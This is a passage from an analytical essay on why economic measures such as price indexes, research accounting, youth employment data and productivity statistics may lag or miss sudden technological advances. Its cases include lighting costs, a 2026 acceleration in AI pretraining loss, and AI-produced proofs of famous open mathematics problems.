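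The economic measures therefore correctly showed that atomic bombs were not a bargain in 1945, but they took about five years to show the military advantage. A government that tracked only cost would have noticed little in 1945, even though one country could already destroy a city with one plane.

### The price of light

The economist William Nordhaus studied lighting because light itself has stayed the same while most other products have changed greatly. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996), he estimated the price of light back to Babylonian times. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his series in working time. A thousand lumen-hours is about as much light as an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. Buying that much light took more than five hours of work around 1800 and less than a second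 by 1992.

Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes overstate the growth in the price of light since the early 1800s by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The error is less than 4% a year, but it compounds over almost two centuries.

The indexes missed the fall because they followed the prices of things people bought to make light, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. Suppose 1,000 lumen-hours cost 40 cents by candle, and a new oil lamp provides them for 10 cents. Candle prices stay the same in the year before the lamp enters the index, and lamp and oil prices stay the same in the year after. Statisticians who simply join the two series will report no change in price, although light now costs 75% less.

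A price index can miss improvements to an existing product in the same way. If a new bulb needs half as much electricity, light becomes cheaper, but the price of a kilowatt-hour stays the same. If the index missed ten such halvings, it would be wrong by a factor of 1,024, which is within Nordhaus's range.

In the case of light, the official measure never recorded the advance. When adoption lags, the statistics catch up as more people use the technology. But an index that leaves out the switch from candles to lamps never adds it back, even when every household has a lamp. Lighting also improved in many steps, not in one jump as in the nuclear case. Still, an index that can miss a thousandfold change over two centuries could also miss a sudden one.

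Working time per lumen-hour is an economic measure, and it showed the whole fall because it tracks the price of the result people want rather than the product they buy. A price index for AI could repeat the old mistake by tracking a $20 monthly subscription, which would show no change if the model improved and the price stayed the same. Tracking the cost of an acceptable tax return would show the improvement. But few AI products are as constant as light. Advice from a 2026 model may be better than advice from a 2023 model in ways that no common unit can measure.

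### A bend in pretraining loss

For AI in 2026, one technical measure that sped up sharply is pretraining loss. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant, among other things. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage. It measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

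loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

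In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses of 13 models on the same code from OpenAI's own software. Two straight lines fit the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

At the faster rate, the loss would fall by 0.117 in the nine months to November, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate jump, and the data show the loss starting to fall faster instead of dropping suddenly. If the faster rate continued, the loss would be ten years ahead of the old trend by the autumn of 2027.

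However, the bend may exaggerate how much AI's overall ability changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet the win-or-tie rate of OpenAI's models on GDPval rose from 14% with GPT-4o to 71% with GPT-5.2. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Much of the progress before 2026 therefore didn't show up in loss, so loss can improve suddenly without a sudden improvement in what models can do.

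Other measures for 2026 also don't match pretraining loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this ability.

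The acceleration may also be specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements within a few months. If so, the bend reflects one company catching up, and the field may have advanced more steadily. The measurements also have problems, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and the test set is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

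This makes it hard to say how large a change the economic statistics should have shown in 2026. If they show no break, they may have missed one or lagged behind it, or they may agree with the capability indexes.

### A third of the most famous problems

The evidence for a jump is stronger in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so it amounts to at least 34 years of progress at the earlier average rate, a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition. Even at the previous record pace of four problems in a year, resolving 32 would have taken eight years.

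The count measures how famous the problems are, not how difficult or useful. It is also limited, since no more than 68 problems remain on the list. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI's results were not just easy counterexamples.

Many of the new proofs were cheap to produce. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if every attempt cost the same, each result cost between about $1,000 and $11,000 with failures included. Some results took far more computing, including one on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers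 are distributed. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis in November.

### Why the proofs have almost no market price

OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis is an example of a major advance that customers have little reason to buy. It rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where mathematicians had never excluded them. Leech and colleagues call its significance unprecedented but list its practicality as "none". The result does make some algorithms deterministic, such as one that tests whether a number is prime. But programmers already use fast randomized versions with a negligible chance of error, so a bank whose software already works gains almost nothing from eliminating that chance.

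Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process signals, but the theoretical speedup is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt the method soon. He expects some of the ideas behind the 372 results to have practical value, but only once people or AI models understand them well enough to apply them.

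Even a useful theorem is hard to sell, because anyone can use the result for free once someone publishes a proof. A patent can cover a machine that applies a theorem, but not the theorem itself. The best-known prize for any of these results is the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered for settling the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in that much revenue about every five minutes at their August 2026 run rate.

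US statisticians count research as investment in the national accounts, but they value much of it at what it cost to do. Suppose a mathematician on $100,000 a year would need five years to prove a theorem, and AI proves it for $10,000. The accounts would record $10,000 of research instead of $500,000, although the theorem is the same. A sudden fall in the cost of proofs could therefore look like a decline in research.

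Economic measures have so far been mostly accurate about the proofs, because the proofs have let hardly anyone do anything of commercial value that they couldn't do before. If Aaronson is right about future uses, the value will come later, and much of it will go to people who never pay the company that found the proof. But the ability that produced the proofs could show its value much sooner, because customers can pay for a model that reasons better even if they have no interest in prime numbers.

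### Young workers and AI

Employment statistics show a possible effect of AI, but it began long before the advances of 2026. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed US jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

A companion project, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), shows how such a gap develops. It uses five years of payroll records from the same 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers in matched occupations in November 2022. It sorts more than 730 occupations into five groups by their Eloundou exposure scores and compares the groups' employment growth since ChatGPT's release that month.

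| Workers | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |
| Ages 22–25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |

At these rates, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was about 18% lower relative to the least exposed by April 2026, when the data end. This is close to the 19% in the August study. The effect on total employment is much smaller. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38.3%. If young workers were spread across occupations like other workers, the 18% shortfall would equal about half a percent of all jobs in the sample.

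Comparing workers of the same age controls for anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring, but not for other changes that hit exposed occupations harder. Software development, for example, is highly exposed to AI and also sensitive to interest rates and well suited to remote work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the pattern remained when they controlled for interest rates and remote work and when they excluded the technology industry. But Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, whose study is also in the Stanford lab's review, found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring.

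Studies that compare firms come closer to isolating AI's effect on employment. The lab describes one in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to those that didn't. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the US but no link between it and whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Neither comparison is conclusive, because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, and a firm that doesn't use AI can still hire less if it loses business to a competitor that does.

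In October 2026, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Both can be true because a firm can stop hiring juniors long before its total staff shrinks noticeably. A Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause. AI may still have had a small additional effect, but a fall in youth hiring alone is poor evidence of it.

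The timing makes it hard to link these findings to the jumps of 2026. The gap in US employment opened while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. AI could still have caused the gap, because models were improving in other ways, but the 2026 acceleration could not have. The lab's payroll data end about two months after the bend in loss, before nearly all of the 32 mathematical results and before the best score on the Remote Labor Index passed 40%.

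### No break in productivity

US productivity statistics showed no jump either. The Stanford lab tracks 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it had found no evidence for seven, mild evidence for three and strong evidence for two. Total factor productivity was growing no faster than in recent years.

Total factor productivity is a poor measure of AI's economic effect because it is a residual. Statisticians calculate output growth, subtract the part explained by added labor and capital, and call the rest productivity. The rest reflects better management, changes in the mix of industries and data errors as well as AI. The figure can also fall while companies reorganize, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

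GDP can also overstate AI's economic value. Building a data center adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI it runs later proves useful. The lab counts the rising share of computing equipment in companies' total equipment as mild evidence of transformation, but this share has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. The lab counts the growing share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers as strong evidence. That share was rising long before current AI systems existed, so it could suggest an AI-driven transformation where none has occurred.

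Delay most likely explains why productivity showed no break when AI improved at ordinary office work in 2026. Companies had not had time to reorganize around models released that year, and even if they had, most of the data came too early to show the results. The Stanford payroll data could miss an effect on freelancers even later on, because companies usually don't put people they hire by the project on the payroll.
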